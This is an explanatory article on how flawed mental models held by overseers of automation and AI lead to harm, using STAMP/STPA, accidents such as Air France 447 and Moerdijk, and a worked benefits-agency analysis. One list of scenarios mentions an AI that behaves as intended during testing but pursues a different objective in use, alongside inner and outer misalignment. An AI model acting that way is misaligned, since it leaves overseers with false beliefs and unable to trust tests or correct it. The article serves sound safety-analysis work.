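# Flawed process models held by people who oversee AI systems

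## What a process model is, and how a wrong one leads to accidents

A process model is a controller's picture of what state the thing it controls is in, how that thing behaves, and how it will respond to an action. The controller may be a thermostat, a pilot, a hospital manager or a government agency. When it is a person, engineers usually call the picture a mental model. The idea comes from control theory, and it matters for safety because a controller relies entirely on this picture to choose its actions. If the picture is wrong, a careful and competent person can do something dangerous for reasons that seem good at the time.

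People who oversee AI systems are controllers in this sense. They include the driver of a partly automated car, the doctor who reads a scan with the help of a diagnostic program, the manager who decides whether to deploy a system, and the regulator who can suspend it. All of them act on beliefs about software whose workings they mostly cannot see. When an overseer fails to prevent harm, a common explanation is automation bias, which is roughly too much trust in the machine. Another explanation, based on process models, is that the overseer acted sensibly on a false belief. The two explanations call for different remedies.

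### The control loop

The use of process models to explain accidents comes mainly from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) set out an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while its controllers keep its behaviour within certain limits, which she calls safety constraints. An accident means that the control was inadequate somewhere, whether or not anything broke. Older methods instead look for the component that broke and trace the chain of events that followed.

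The basic unit is a loop between a controller and the process it controls. The controller issues control actions, such as braking, closing a valve or suspending a licence, and receives feedback, such as instrument readings, reports or complaints. It uses the feedback to update its process model and choose its next action. A thermostat is about the simplest case. Its model holds the current temperature, the set temperature, and perhaps a rule or two about how a room warms up. When the sensor reading falls below the set temperature, the thermostat turns the heater on. New readings update the model, and the thermostat turns the heater off when they reach the set temperature.

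An air traffic controller runs the same loop with a much larger model. Leveson argues that both models must contain the same kinds of information: how the system's variables ought to relate to one another, what their current values are, and how the process can change from one state to another. Her MIT colleague John Thomas (2018) labels the process model "beliefs" in his diagram of the loop, which he applies to both people and computers. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) divides a human controller's model into the states of the process, its behaviours and the environment around it.

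Loops also stack. The manager of an oil refinery controls a process made up of staff and equipment, and needs to know how well the crews are trained, how well they maintain the safety equipment, and whether they follow the safety requirements. The chief executive has a much less detailed picture of any one refinery and needs a broader one that covers all of them. Leveson calls the whole stack, up to and including regulators, the safety control structure.

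Engineers who build a system have process models too, of the system and of their own project. Leveson's example is the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar satellite it was carrying, which she traces to a typing error on a tape of data for the flight software. Each group involved in testing thought another group was testing the software with the actual tape, but none of them was. Their mistake was about their colleagues' work, so knowing more about rockets would not have corrected it.

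### Four conditions for control, and four ways to lose it

Leveson lists four conditions that a controller must meet. They belong to the tradition of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on hazard analysis, send readers with an interest in that history to W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* of 1956. The conditions are:

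- **Goal.** The controller must have a goal. In STAMP the goal is the set of safety constraints that the controller has to enforce.
- **Action.** The controller must be able to affect the state of the process.
- **Observability.** The controller must be able to find out the state of the process.
- **Model.** The controller must be, or contain, a model of the process.

An auditor can check the first three mostly by looking at a job description, buttons and a screen. The fourth is harder to check when the controller is a person, because it is in that person's head.

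Leveson's central claim, which concerns the fourth condition, is that accidents often occur when the process model does not match the process. She thinks this is especially true of accidents that involve complex digital technology, human error, or components that each work as intended but interact badly. The mismatch causes accidents by leading to one of four kinds of unsafe control action.

1. The controller gives a command that is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy, as they always did, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The reversers had not deployed, so the power drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.
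2. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. Before a reactor exploded at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014, the operators left the manual trip switches alone, because they took the alarms and the swings in pressure for normal.
3. The controller gives a potentially correct command too early or too late. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down its descent engines on landing. Its software did so about 40 metres above the planet, after noise from the sensors on the landing legs had registered as a touchdown.
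4. The controller stops an action too soon or keeps it up too long. Pilots in an Austrian university's flight simulator kept breaking the pedals, because they braked harder and longer than they would in a real aircraft. The simulator left out the small dip of the nose by which a pilot can feel that the aircraft has come to a stop.

The problem in the fourth example damaged only the pedals, but the example isolates the cause very clearly, because the pilots had the same skill in both cockpits and the university could fix the problem by changing the software rather than the pilots.

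Leveson cites many cases to support the claim that wrong process models often lead to accidents, but gives no count, so "often" is as precise as the claim can be. The claim also stops explaining anything if an investigator always infers a person's belief from the act it would have justified, because every human error then counts as a wrong process model. For example, the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, left the mooring with the doors of the car deck open, and Leveson explains this by saying that he thought they were shut. That explanation is hard to doubt, but in general the claim needs evidence of what the person believed beyond the act itself.

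### How a model comes to be wrong

Leveson describes several ways a process model can be wrong. It may be wrong from the start because of poor design or training. Feedback may be missing or incorrect, or the controller may receive good feedback but update the model wrongly. Feedback may also arrive late, so that the model accurately describes an earlier state of the process but not the current one. She cites the basic principle that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

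Many wrong process models begin with the people who design the system. Leveson distinguishes the designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system. The designer forms a model before the plant exists, and it describes ideal or average components. For example, it may use a valve's average closing time, though individual valves close faster or slower. Operators' instructions and training are based on that model and inherit its gaps. The plant already differs from the drawings when it opens, and it keeps changing as parts wear and people modify it. Written procedures lag behind these changes.

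Operators close the gap by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, and they sometimes discover the current limit of safe behaviour by crossing it. Leveson thinks operators need to experiment like this to keep their models current. She criticises designers of highly automated systems for removing the chance to do so and then being surprised when operators' beliefs are out of date. She also considers it unfair that organisations treat operators who depart from procedure as doing their job if they turn out to be right, but often blame them if they turn out to be wrong, even when their belief was reasonable given the information available.

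### Why a supervisor of automation needs two models

Someone who steers a boat by hand needs a model of the boat and the water. If they supervise an autopilot instead, they also need a model of the autopilot that covers what mode it is in, what information it is using, and what it will do next. The autopilot is also a controller, with its own process model that can be wrong too.

In the Moscow landing, the pilots were right about the aircraft, which was on the ground and running out of runway, but wrong about the automation. Because the touchdown had been soft and there was a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels had not activated, and the reversers would not deploy without that signal. An even smaller error led to an Airbus A320 accident at Bangalore, which Leveson also discusses. The pilot had disconnected his flight director, a guidance aid, and assumed that the copilot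 would do the same, but the copilot did not. As a result, when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft went into a mode called open descent instead of the mode the pilot expected, in which the autothrottle controls the airspeed. The aircraft crashed short of the runway.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) restates Leveson's condition that a controller must have a model of the process being controlled, and adds that a human controller should also have a model of how the AI behaves. An overseer's model of the AI is often the weaker of the two. A radiologist with twenty years of practice knows a great deal about lungs but may know very little about which scans the software tends to misread.

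Dobbe uses "process model" for the whole set of four conditions, not only the last. He can therefore describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud and a risk-classification system played a part, as a sheer lack of a process model. Under that heading he includes the illegitimate data used in the decisions, the absence of safeguards, and ignorance of what the decisions did to the families. In Leveson's terms, the first is a fault of observability, the second is a fault of goals, and only the third concerns the model. From here on, "process model" has Leveson's narrower sense.

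### What a wrong model is not

A wrong belief is one of several things that can cause an overseer to fail. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026) restates the theory for the chemical industry. She distinguishes a controller whose decision-making is flawed from one whose model of the process doesn't match its real state, and she lists incorrect, missing or delayed feedback among the causes of the mismatch. Her main example is the Moerdijk explosion, which can illustrate most of the distinctions.

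The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace the catalyst in a reactor. The restart included warming the reactor with ethylbenzene. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst and that a runaway reaction was therefore impossible. This process model was originally right, and scientific tests had shown the catalyst to be non-reactive. It became wrong as the composition of the catalyst changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell installations, without an explosion.

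*Missing feedback* was a separate fault. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots that formed, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. Missing feedback very often produces a wrong model, as it did here, but either can occur without the other. An overseer who knows that a gauge is broken has a gap in their model but no false belief, and can slow down or stop.

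A *bad decision rule* leads to the wrong action even when the belief is correct. The work instructions at Moerdijk omitted the flow of nitrogen, which turned out to matter. An operator who followed them and understood every reading on the panel could still have gone wrong. The bad rule came from a wrong belief, since the designers and operators had assumed that nitrogen flow was not critical. Each kind of fault can cause the other, which is one reason the two are mixed up in accident reports.

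Leveson also describes *lack of authority*, where the organisation has not assigned the controller the control actions that the job requires. An overseer in this position can see and understand the danger but be unable to do anything about it. Machines can also leave a controller unable to act. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2019) uses a 2008 Learjet accident in South Carolina as a teaching case. A tyre explosion damaged the landing-gear sensors during a rejected take-off, and the computer did not carry out the pilots' commands for reverse thrust. Correcting the pilots' beliefs would not have restored their control over the reversers.

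A rough test, then, is whether the same overseer, with the same powers and rules, would have acted differently if they had held the true belief. If so, the process model was at fault; otherwise, the investigator should look at the rule or the authority. The test does not show why the belief was wrong. To find that out, the investigator would need to examine the feedback and training the overseer received.

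### Air France 447

The stall of Air France 447 is a hard case for that test. As the Flight Safety Foundation recounts, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it left cruise flight at 35,000 feet and descended into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the captain had left the cockpit before the trouble began, and two copilots were at the controls.

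According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes used to measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls reverted to what Airbus calls alternate law. The crew then made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and never connected the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it. The aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose.

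The aircraft had stalled, and its computers would no longer prevent a stall. We can only infer what the crew believed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* relays the BEA's finding that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never mentioned the warning, the shaking (buffet) that comes with an approaching stall, or the stall itself. The aircraft did not directly display its angle of attack, the quantity that defines a stall. One explanation for their silence, from Human Factors 101's commentary *Air France Flight 447* rather than from investigators, is that the crew expected bad weather, took the shaking for turbulence, and believed the aircraft would not let them stall it.

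The second of those beliefs would make the action look reasonable. In normal operation, the flight computers of an A330 block commands that would stall the aircraft, so a pilot who pulls the nose up too far gets little worse than a steep climb. In alternate law, the computers restrict the pilot less, and the same pull can cause a stall. A crew that had not registered the change of mode would have been flying with a process model that was correct for normal operation but wrong for alternate law. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, used scenarios from this accident to demonstrate an extension of STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP. Analysts use the extension to examine why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person who takes it.

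The belief came partly from the automation itself. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster*, examine how cockpit automation limits the experience that pilots can gain. This is a severe form of Leveson's worry about experiment, because if the computers always catch the error, the pilot never learns what happens when they do not. The designers' model of the pilot was also flawed. In *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), the same three researchers observe that Airbus designers had apparently not conceived of a crew that could be in a prolonged stall and fail to recognise it.

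A wrong process model explains only part of this accident. AVweb's account of the report links the first sharp nose-up input to the conditions of high-altitude flight in turbulence, which sounds more like a startled reaction than a considered belief. A wrong model better explains why the crew still did not lower the nose during a minute or more of warnings. Missing feedback is also part of the explanation, since the airspeeds were unreliable and the angle of attack was not displayed. A sound procedure existed, but the crew did not recognise the situation to which it applied, though their failure to use it can look like a bad decision rule.

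EASA, the European aviation regulator, sat further up the control structure and had an accurate model of the fault, but the outcome was the same. AVweb quotes the report as saying that EASA had analysed earlier cases of probe icing, confirmed that the failure was severe, and decided not to require a change of probe. That decision may have rested on a mistaken belief about how crews would cope, which would be a wrong process model, or on a judgement about what level of risk justifies an order, which would be a decision rule.

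### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and to discount, or not look for, information that contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the software marks healthy tissue and the radiologist orders a biopsy that her own reading of the scan would not have supported. Complacency is a related term for monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants.

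By these definitions, the crew's response to the 54 seconds of stall warning over the Atlantic was not automation bias, because the automated warning was correct and the crew did not act on it.

Other accidents are harder to classify. Dobbe discusses the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway in May 2016 while the car's Autopilot was on. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design permitted the driver's "overreliance on the automation" and let him disengage from driving for long periods. It also found that the system was neither designed nor able to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The Board's description fits complacency, but it would fit equally well a driver who believed that the car could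 detect a crossing truck and watched the road about as closely as that belief required. Complacency is defined by how much a person monitors, not why, so a false belief about the automation can cause it.

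## List what each overseer must know and how a wrong belief leads to harm

After an accident, investigators ask what the people involved believed. An analyst can ask the same question before a system has hurt anyone. The usual method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas built on STAMP. The analyst starts with the harms to be prevented and works backwards to the decisions that could cause them, then to the beliefs behind those decisions.

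*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. In the second step, it helps to list separately what each overseer can do and what information reaches them, because this tends to show what information is missing.

All the steps use the same invented example. A government agency pays a monthly housing benefit. Every night a statistical model scores the claims and flags those from households that appear to be no longer eligible. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim and can continue the payment, suspend it, or ask the household for documents. A team manager supervises the caseworkers. The agency head decides whether and how the agency uses the model. A data-protection authority can investigate the agency and order it to stop particular uses of personal data.

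### Name the losses and hazards

A loss is damage to something that the people with a stake in the system value and are not willing to lose. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the benefits agency, the analyst might write:

- A household loses its home or goes without food. The hazard is that an eligible household does not receive its benefit.
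- The public loses money. The hazard is that the agency pays a household that is not eligible.
- People lose their privacy or their equal treatment. The hazard is that the agency uses personal data to decide claims in a way that the law forbids.

An unpaid benefit counts as a hazard because some families have no savings and could lose their homes without the money.

The main choice at this step is which losses to include. STPA identifies only causes of the listed losses. Harrington (2025) points out in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that two analyses of one system can therefore produce largely different results if they start from different losses. If the agency listed only the loss of public money, the analyst would find many routes to an overpayment and none to a wrongful suspension. Suspending the payment would then look like the safe action in every doubtful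 case.

Analysts of AI systems usually need a longer list of losses than engineers have traditionally used. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a sepsis warning for premature babies in the Netherlands, an insulin-dosing algorithm in Canada, and the image generators that some artists use for storyboards. They found the traditional losses of life, property and environment too narrow. The six losses they listed for the image generators included loss of creativity, diversity and reputation, and none was of the traditional kind.

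Harrington's rule is that a hazard describes the whole system and never names a component, a device failure or one person's decision. "The model flags an eligible household" breaks this rule. It is one possible cause of an unpaid benefit, and an analyst who records it as the hazard will overlook households that go unpaid for other reasons. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) examines a system at the Aerospace Corporation in which language models search managers' weekly reports for risks that could affect several customers. Its hazards include flawed model logic and malware in open-source models, which are causes under Harrington's rule.

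People who know the system can often spot bad wording. In Harrington's case study of at-home medical tests, one hazard originally read "patients receive insufficient care". Physicians objected that this would cover a patient who died of a disease with no known treatment. The final version refers to care below the acceptable standard.

The analyst must also decide where the system ends. Rismani and colleagues drew their boundaries around processes in which someone made decisions, such as collecting data or publishing an image, rather than around the AI model. Developers could choose the data and the design but had little control over what the model learned. The researchers found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to establish whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard.

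### Draw the control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the controllers at the top and the process they control at the bottom. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. In the example, the order from top to bottom is the data-protection authority, the agency head, the team manager, the caseworker, and the claims and payments.

How much detail to draw is a matter of judgement. Harrington warns that people cannot make sense of a diagram with too many parts, while one with too few will miss unsafe interactions. She compares the decision to choosing a map, where a subway map distorts distances above ground but is still the right one for changing trains. Thomas starts with a few large boxes and zooms in where the analysis needs it. An analyst can use different levels of detail for different questions.

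If the analyst drew the whole agency as one box, the diagram would hide the important fact that a separate appeals office handles complaints about suspensions and never writes to the caseworkers. An analyst who cannot say which person would receive a given piece of information has probably included too little detail. If the agency's staff cannot find a mistake in the diagram, it may be accurate, or it may be too detailed for them to follow.

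The AI model is the hardest part to place. Rismani and colleagues found that the same AI component can be a controlled process in one setting and a controller in another. In their sepsis example, the warning officially supported physicians' decisions, but it would constrain those decisions if a hospital made its use mandatory. Similarly, if a caseworker at the benefits agency must write a justification for clearing a flag but not for suspending a payment, the flag works much like an instruction to suspend. The analyst should find out how the agency uses the flags in practice before drawing the arrows, and may need two diagrams if teams use them differently.

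As Harrington notes, most organisations were not designed as a whole. Their real control structures therefore often lack feedback, or entire loops, that a sensible designer would have included. The analyst should leave those gaps in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues drew nine diagrams for their three systems and repeatedly found missing feedback between teams. For example, model developers often used a dataset that another group had collected earlier, and had no way to send feedback to that group.

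### List each overseer's control actions and feedback

For the benefits agency, the list might look like this.

| Overseer | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Continue, suspend or restore a payment; ask for documents | The flag and its score; the household's file; any documents it sends |
| Team manager | Assign cases; set targets; order a second review | Number of cases closed; monthly total of successful appeals |
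| Agency head | Set the score at which the model flags a claim; withdraw the model | Quarterly savings; the developer's test results from before launch |
| Data-protection authority | Demand documents; audit the agency; order it to stop | The agency's own assessment of the model; complaints from the public |

An entry belongs in the middle column only if the overseer can do it in practice. If the manager has to approve each cleared flag, the caseworker can only propose clearing it, even if the agency's policy allows caseworkers to overrule the model at any time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning components, counts human oversight, including processes, training, monitoring and alerting, as a controller. An analyst who writes only "human oversight" in a box has not yet identified a control action. One way to check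 an entry is to ask for the button, form or letter the overseer would use to carry it out.

The feedback column should list only the information that reaches the overseer in time for the decision, not what they could get by asking. Harrington explains that people weigh the expected value of information against the effort of obtaining it. Hospital administrators may know that clinicians' views would improve a decision and still rely on assumptions, because asking seems to take too much effort. The team manager in the example could ask the appeals office for its case files but has never done so, so the table lists only the monthly total.

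### Find the unsafe control actions

The analyst then checks each control action for the four kinds of unsafe control action: omission, use in the wrong circumstances, bad timing and wrong duration. Harrington's format has four parts, namely the controller, the type, the action and the context. Rismani and colleagues add a link to the hazard. Five of the results for the benefits agency are:

- The caseworker suspends a payment when the household is eligible.
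- The caseworker restores a payment too late after the household has proved that it is eligible.
- The team manager does not order a second review when most of the suspended households are eligible.
- The agency head keeps the model in use too long after a change in the benefit rules has made its flags unreliable.
- The data-protection authority does not audit the agency when the scores depend on a characteristic that the law protects.

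The context is the part that people most easily get wrong. Suspending a payment is unsafe if the household is still eligible, but not if it has stopped being eligible. "The caseworker wrongly suspends a payment" is too vague because "wrongly" leaves out what was wrong. The analyst can also use a properly written context to identify the first belief the overseer needs. Here, the caseworker must know whether the household is eligible, and the manager must know how many of the suspended households are still eligible.

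The analyst can leave out combinations that make no sense. An audit either takes place or does not, so Harrington's analysis has no entry for an audit that lasts too long, and it covers poor audits elsewhere. Timing and duration may deserve more attention than usual with AI systems. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect those two kinds to be particularly hard to deal with, because an AI system can work much faster than the people controlling it. For example, the agency's model can flag more claims in one night than a caseworker can read in a month.

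Rismani and colleagues could apply this step to all three of their systems with little change. The unsafe actions they found came from malfunctions, poor design choices or misuse, and coordination failures, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. They found that an action's safety often depended more on the social setting than on its technical timing.

### Write the loss scenarios

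A loss scenario explains why an overseer might reasonably take the unsafe action, or why a safe action might fail to have its effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) repeats this two-way division from the STPA handbook, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) divides each half in two again. Harrington uses a version that she credits to Thomas, in which the analyst writes exactly four broad scenarios for every unsafe control action. For the caseworker who suspends an eligible household's payment, they are:

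1. Class one: the file correctly shows that the household is eligible, and the caseworker suspends the payment anyway.
2. Class two: the information that reaches the caseworker does not adequately show that the household is eligible, and she suspends the payment.
3. Class three: the caseworker decides to continue the payment, but the payment system receives a suspension. This could happen if an overnight program suspends every claim whose flag is still open.
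4. Class four: the payment system receives the correct instruction, but the household still gets no money, perhaps because the instruction arrived after the monthly payment run.

A wrong belief can cause either of the first two. In a class one case, the payslips in the file show that the household earns less than the limit, and the caseworker reads them correctly. However, she believes the model also checks tax records she cannot see, so she takes the high score as evidence of hidden income. In fact, the model uses only the file in front of her. Clearer payslips would not have changed her decision, because her mistake was about the model.

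In class one, "correct feedback" means feedback that is correct about the context named in the unsafe control action, here the household's eligibility. The caseworker may still lack other information, and in this case her screen doesn't show which records the model uses. Putting the case in class one therefore doesn't mean that the feedback needs no attention.

In an invented example for class two, the model flags 200 claims in a month. Of those households, 60 are no longer eligible and 140 still are, so the flags are right 30% of the time. The caseworker suspends all 200. Only 20 of the eligible households appeal, and all 20 win, but the appeals office restores their payments without telling her. Because she sees no reversals, she believes the flags are almost always right and stops asking for documents that would show who is eligible.

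Her manager has better information but is still badly wrong, seeing 20 successful appeals for 200 suspensions and concluding that 90% of the suspensions were right. The count is accurate, but it mostly measures how many people appeal. Harrington's class two includes this pattern, in which a controller treats information as a direct sign of the system's status although it measures something else.

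In the first two classes, the overseer can also go wrong without any false belief. The caseworker may know that the household is eligible but have to suspend its claim because the rules require her to suspend every claim above a certain score. In classes three and four, she made the right decision, but afterwards she may well wrongly believe that the payment will continue, because that is what her screen shows. She then has no reason to check on the household. The people who receive an instruction can also have wrong beliefs. Harrington's examples include someone who ignores a safe instruction because they think it is unsafe.

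### Ask why a reasonable person would do it

"The caseworker trusted the model too much" is an incomplete explanation because it fits almost any suspension and gives the agency nothing to change except the caseworker. Harrington thinks a scenario that rests on a wrong assumption should identify the assumption and explain how it arose and why the system does not detect or correct it. She adds that people find this hard to do for themselves because they have difficulty telling assumptions from known facts in their own mental models.

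Standard STPA makes analysts consider how conditions lead to human error, but gives them little help in explaining why people behave as they do. In her MIT thesis, *Engineering for Humans*, France (2017) proposed an extension to fill that gap. She and Thomas applied the same extension to Air France 447. The thesis's case study compares four versions of an automated parking system at different levels of automation, and shows that analysts can use the method to compare how designs would affect the driver's role in safety. This matters for AI oversight because the same person with the same training may need quite different beliefs once more of the task is automated.

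The analyst can work out which beliefs a person needs by going through the state of the process, its behaviour and its environment in turn. For state, the caseworker needs to know whether a payment is already suspended or under appeal. For behaviour, she needs to know what raises a score and what happens to a flag that she leaves open. For environment, she needs to know the benefit rules and how employers report pay. Crombie and Byrne's checklist of 21 things that can go wrong in a control loop adds some beliefs that are easy to forget, such as those about whether the sensors work, the past and future, and the need to coordinate with other controllers.

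France's extension covered the operator and the system they operate. Harrington applies the approach at higher levels, to managers and organisations. Her model of a human controller has six parts, and each offers a different possible explanation for the caseworker's suspension.

- *Responsibilities* are what the role requires and permits. The caseworker may have no authority to clear a flag.
- *The mental model* holds her beliefs about the system. She may think that the score draws on tax records.
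- *Information processing* covers how she notices and interprets information and updates her beliefs. She may have learned what a score means before the developer changed the model, and never revised it. Harrington puts cognitive biases here, and automation bias would probably belong with them.
- *The decision-making process* is how she chooses an action. After months of similar cases, she may have a fixed routine for high scores that skips the payslips.
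- *The current goal* is what she is trying to achieve. If her target is thirty closed cases a day, suspending may be the quickest way to close one.
- *Inputs from other controllers and the environment* include instructions, staffing and time. The manager may have told her to suspend when in doubt.

Harrington adapted her model from Thomas's general model of a controller, which also covers machines. She replaced the controller's current state with the goal. A vending machine's response to a button depends on whether someone has paid, while a clinician's response to a patient depends on whether the aim is to cut costs. She also separates how people process information from how computers interpret data. Engineers can program a computer to use all the data it receives, but people have to select what to pay attention to.

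For each part she provides templates with blanks for the controller, the action and the information. There are 113 in all: 46 for class one, 33 for class two, and 17 each for classes three and four. Some fit AI systems very well, though they don't mention them. In one, the controller's mental model was accurate until the system changed. In another, the controller compares two pieces of information that seem independent but come from the same source. The caseworker would make this mistake if she checked the model's score against an income estimate drawn from the same faulty database. In a third, someone who is supposed to verify information rarely finds an error and starts to skip the check to save time.

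There are many class one templates because human-factors researchers have written a lot about people who misread or ignore good information. The number does not show that such cases are more common than cases of bad information. Harrington turned all 113 templates into prompts for a single unsafe control action by a medical regulator, then refined them with experts and further research. Doing the same for just the five unsafe control actions listed for the benefits agency would produce 565 prompts. An analyst will have to discard most of them quickly and should note why.

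### Add the beliefs that concern the AI itself

General templates do not tell an analyst what people tend to get wrong about AI. Barrett and colleagues, who work with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, drew up a list for that purpose. An overseer may misunderstand the AI's objectives, its capabilities, its past behaviour, the way it changes through updates, or the difference between the cases it now receives and those it was trained on. From these they derive six scenarios in which the process model is at fault. Applied to the benefits agency, they look like this:

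1. The developers trained the AI towards the wrong objective, and tests did not reveal the difference. The agency head believes that the model predicts which households are ineligible. The developers actually trained it on past suspensions, because those were the records they had, so it predicts what caseworkers used to do. Testing it against the same records would make it look accurate. Researchers call this outer misalignment.
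2. The developers chose the right objective, but the AI learned another one during training, which researchers call inner misalignment. In the old data, ineligible households may have happened to use paper forms more often, and the model may have learned to give paper forms high scores.
3. An AI system may behave as its overseers intend during testing and pursue a different objective in use, so that good test results leave them with a false belief.
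4. The overseer underestimates what the AI can do, and the safeguards suit a weaker system. The data-protection authority believes that the model cannot take ethnicity into account because the agency deleted that field, but the model can partly reconstruct it from names and addresses.
5. The overseer overestimates the AI and relies on it for something it cannot do. The caseworker believes that the model recognises dishonesty, when it only recognises figures that do not match.
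6. The environment changes and the overseer does not notice. New benefit rules take effect, the model's flags become much less reliable, and the agency head still relies on the test results from before launch.

The second example only loosely matches the scenario Barrett and colleagues describe, because their AI pursues a goal of its own and a model that scores benefit claims does not. The first, fifth and sixth scenarios don't require this capability and apply to quite simple software.

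The list is also narrower than an analyst of the benefits agency would like. Barrett and colleagues considered only a human controlling a process that contains an AI, and only during operation. They included managers and regulators only as a source of safety constraints, and they left out systems in which an AI helps the human controller decide. The caseworker's flags arguably fall into that last group. The six scenarios are therefore best used as starting points for analyzing this case, and Barrett and colleagues describe the wider set of scenarios as non-exhaustive.

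It can also be unclear where to file a scenario. STPA separates a controller's beliefs from its decision-making logic, or control algorithm. Barrett and colleagues place under the control algorithm a case in which officials relax safety rules because they take the absence of accidents as proof that the rules were unnecessary. That is a false belief about the process, and the officials would presumably have kept the rules if they had known better. In another of their scenarios, controllers recognise that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to because the organisation depends on it, so correcting their beliefs would not help. An analyst who wants to know whether a wrong belief is to blame should go by the scenario's content, not its heading.

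Rismani and colleagues propose one more group of scenarios, in which retraining, updates or wider use can change what a system does faster than people update their safeguards and assumptions. The group is useful, but they overstate its novelty when they call it unique to AI. The catalyst at Shell Moerdijk also changed while people went on believing the old test results, and Thomas's general chart of causes includes changes to the process over time. With AI, the change can be much quicker and harder to see. A supplier could replace the agency's model overnight without changing how the caseworker's screen looks.

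### What analysts have found in AI systems

People who apply these methods to AI do find wrong beliefs, but the evidence does not show how much harm those beliefs cause. Rismani and colleagues list incorrect mental models among the recurring problems in their three case studies. They think the problem is characteristic of AI tools for non-experts, because trained specialists have traditionally operated safety-critical software. But expertise in the subject is not enough. In their sepsis example, a physician who does not understand why the alarm went off could order the wrong laboratory test or make the wrong diagnosis.

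For the system that searches weekly reports, Crombie and Byrne divided the control structure into 13 smaller loops. They attribute 19 loss scenarios to flaws in a process model, 25 to inadequate feedback, and another 39 to poor control algorithms, unsafe input from other controllers, and failures of the controller itself. These figures add up to 83, but they report a total of 69 in their slides and do not explain the difference. A further 86 scenarios involve control actions that were not carried out properly, or problems in the controlled process.

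Whichever total is right, process models and feedback together account for 44 scenarios, more than half of those that lead to an unsafe control action and a little over a quarter of all the scenarios. But these proportions are weak evidence about real accidents. Crombie and Byrne wrote three scenarios for each of the 13 loops to reach 39, so that number comes from their procedure. They also counted possibilities they had thought of, without weighting them by likelihood.

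The chief engineer's office at the Aerospace Corporation needs to know whether managers put bad news in their weekly reports, since the language models cannot find a risk that nobody wrote down. The office can train the managers, and it gets feedback from the number and source of negative items in the reports. A low number could mean that there are few problems or that managers are keeping quiet about them, and the office could not tell which from the count alone.

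Barrett and colleagues tried their list on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the list easy to apply and many of its entries relevant. This is a weak test, because the same people wrote the list and chose the case. They acknowledge that they did not compare it with other methods and that no hazard analysis can guarantee to find everything. They cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that it could identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

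*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and Thomas says proper training involves about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Rismani and colleagues met monthly with two researchers for eight months on the insulin system alone, while for the sepsis warning they relied mainly on one preliminary meeting and a published paper. An agency with little time could start with the decisions that hurt people most when they go wrong, and write only the class one and class two scenarios for those.

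For the benefits agency, the result might be the following table. Each row starts from something an overseer must know to avoid an unsafe control action. The wrong beliefs are hypotheses, and the analyst still has to find out whether the overseers hold them.

| Overseer | Required belief | Likely wrong belief | Unsafe action | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Which records the score uses | The score reflects tax records that she cannot see | Suspends a payment although the payslips show that the household is eligible | A list of the records behind each score |
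| Caseworker | How often the flags are wrong | Almost every flag is right | Suspends an eligible household's payment without asking for documents | The results of appeals in her own cases |
| Team manager | How many suspended households are eligible | 90% of suspensions are right, because only 10% end in a successful appeal | Does not order a second review | Checks on a random sample of suspensions, including those without an appeal |
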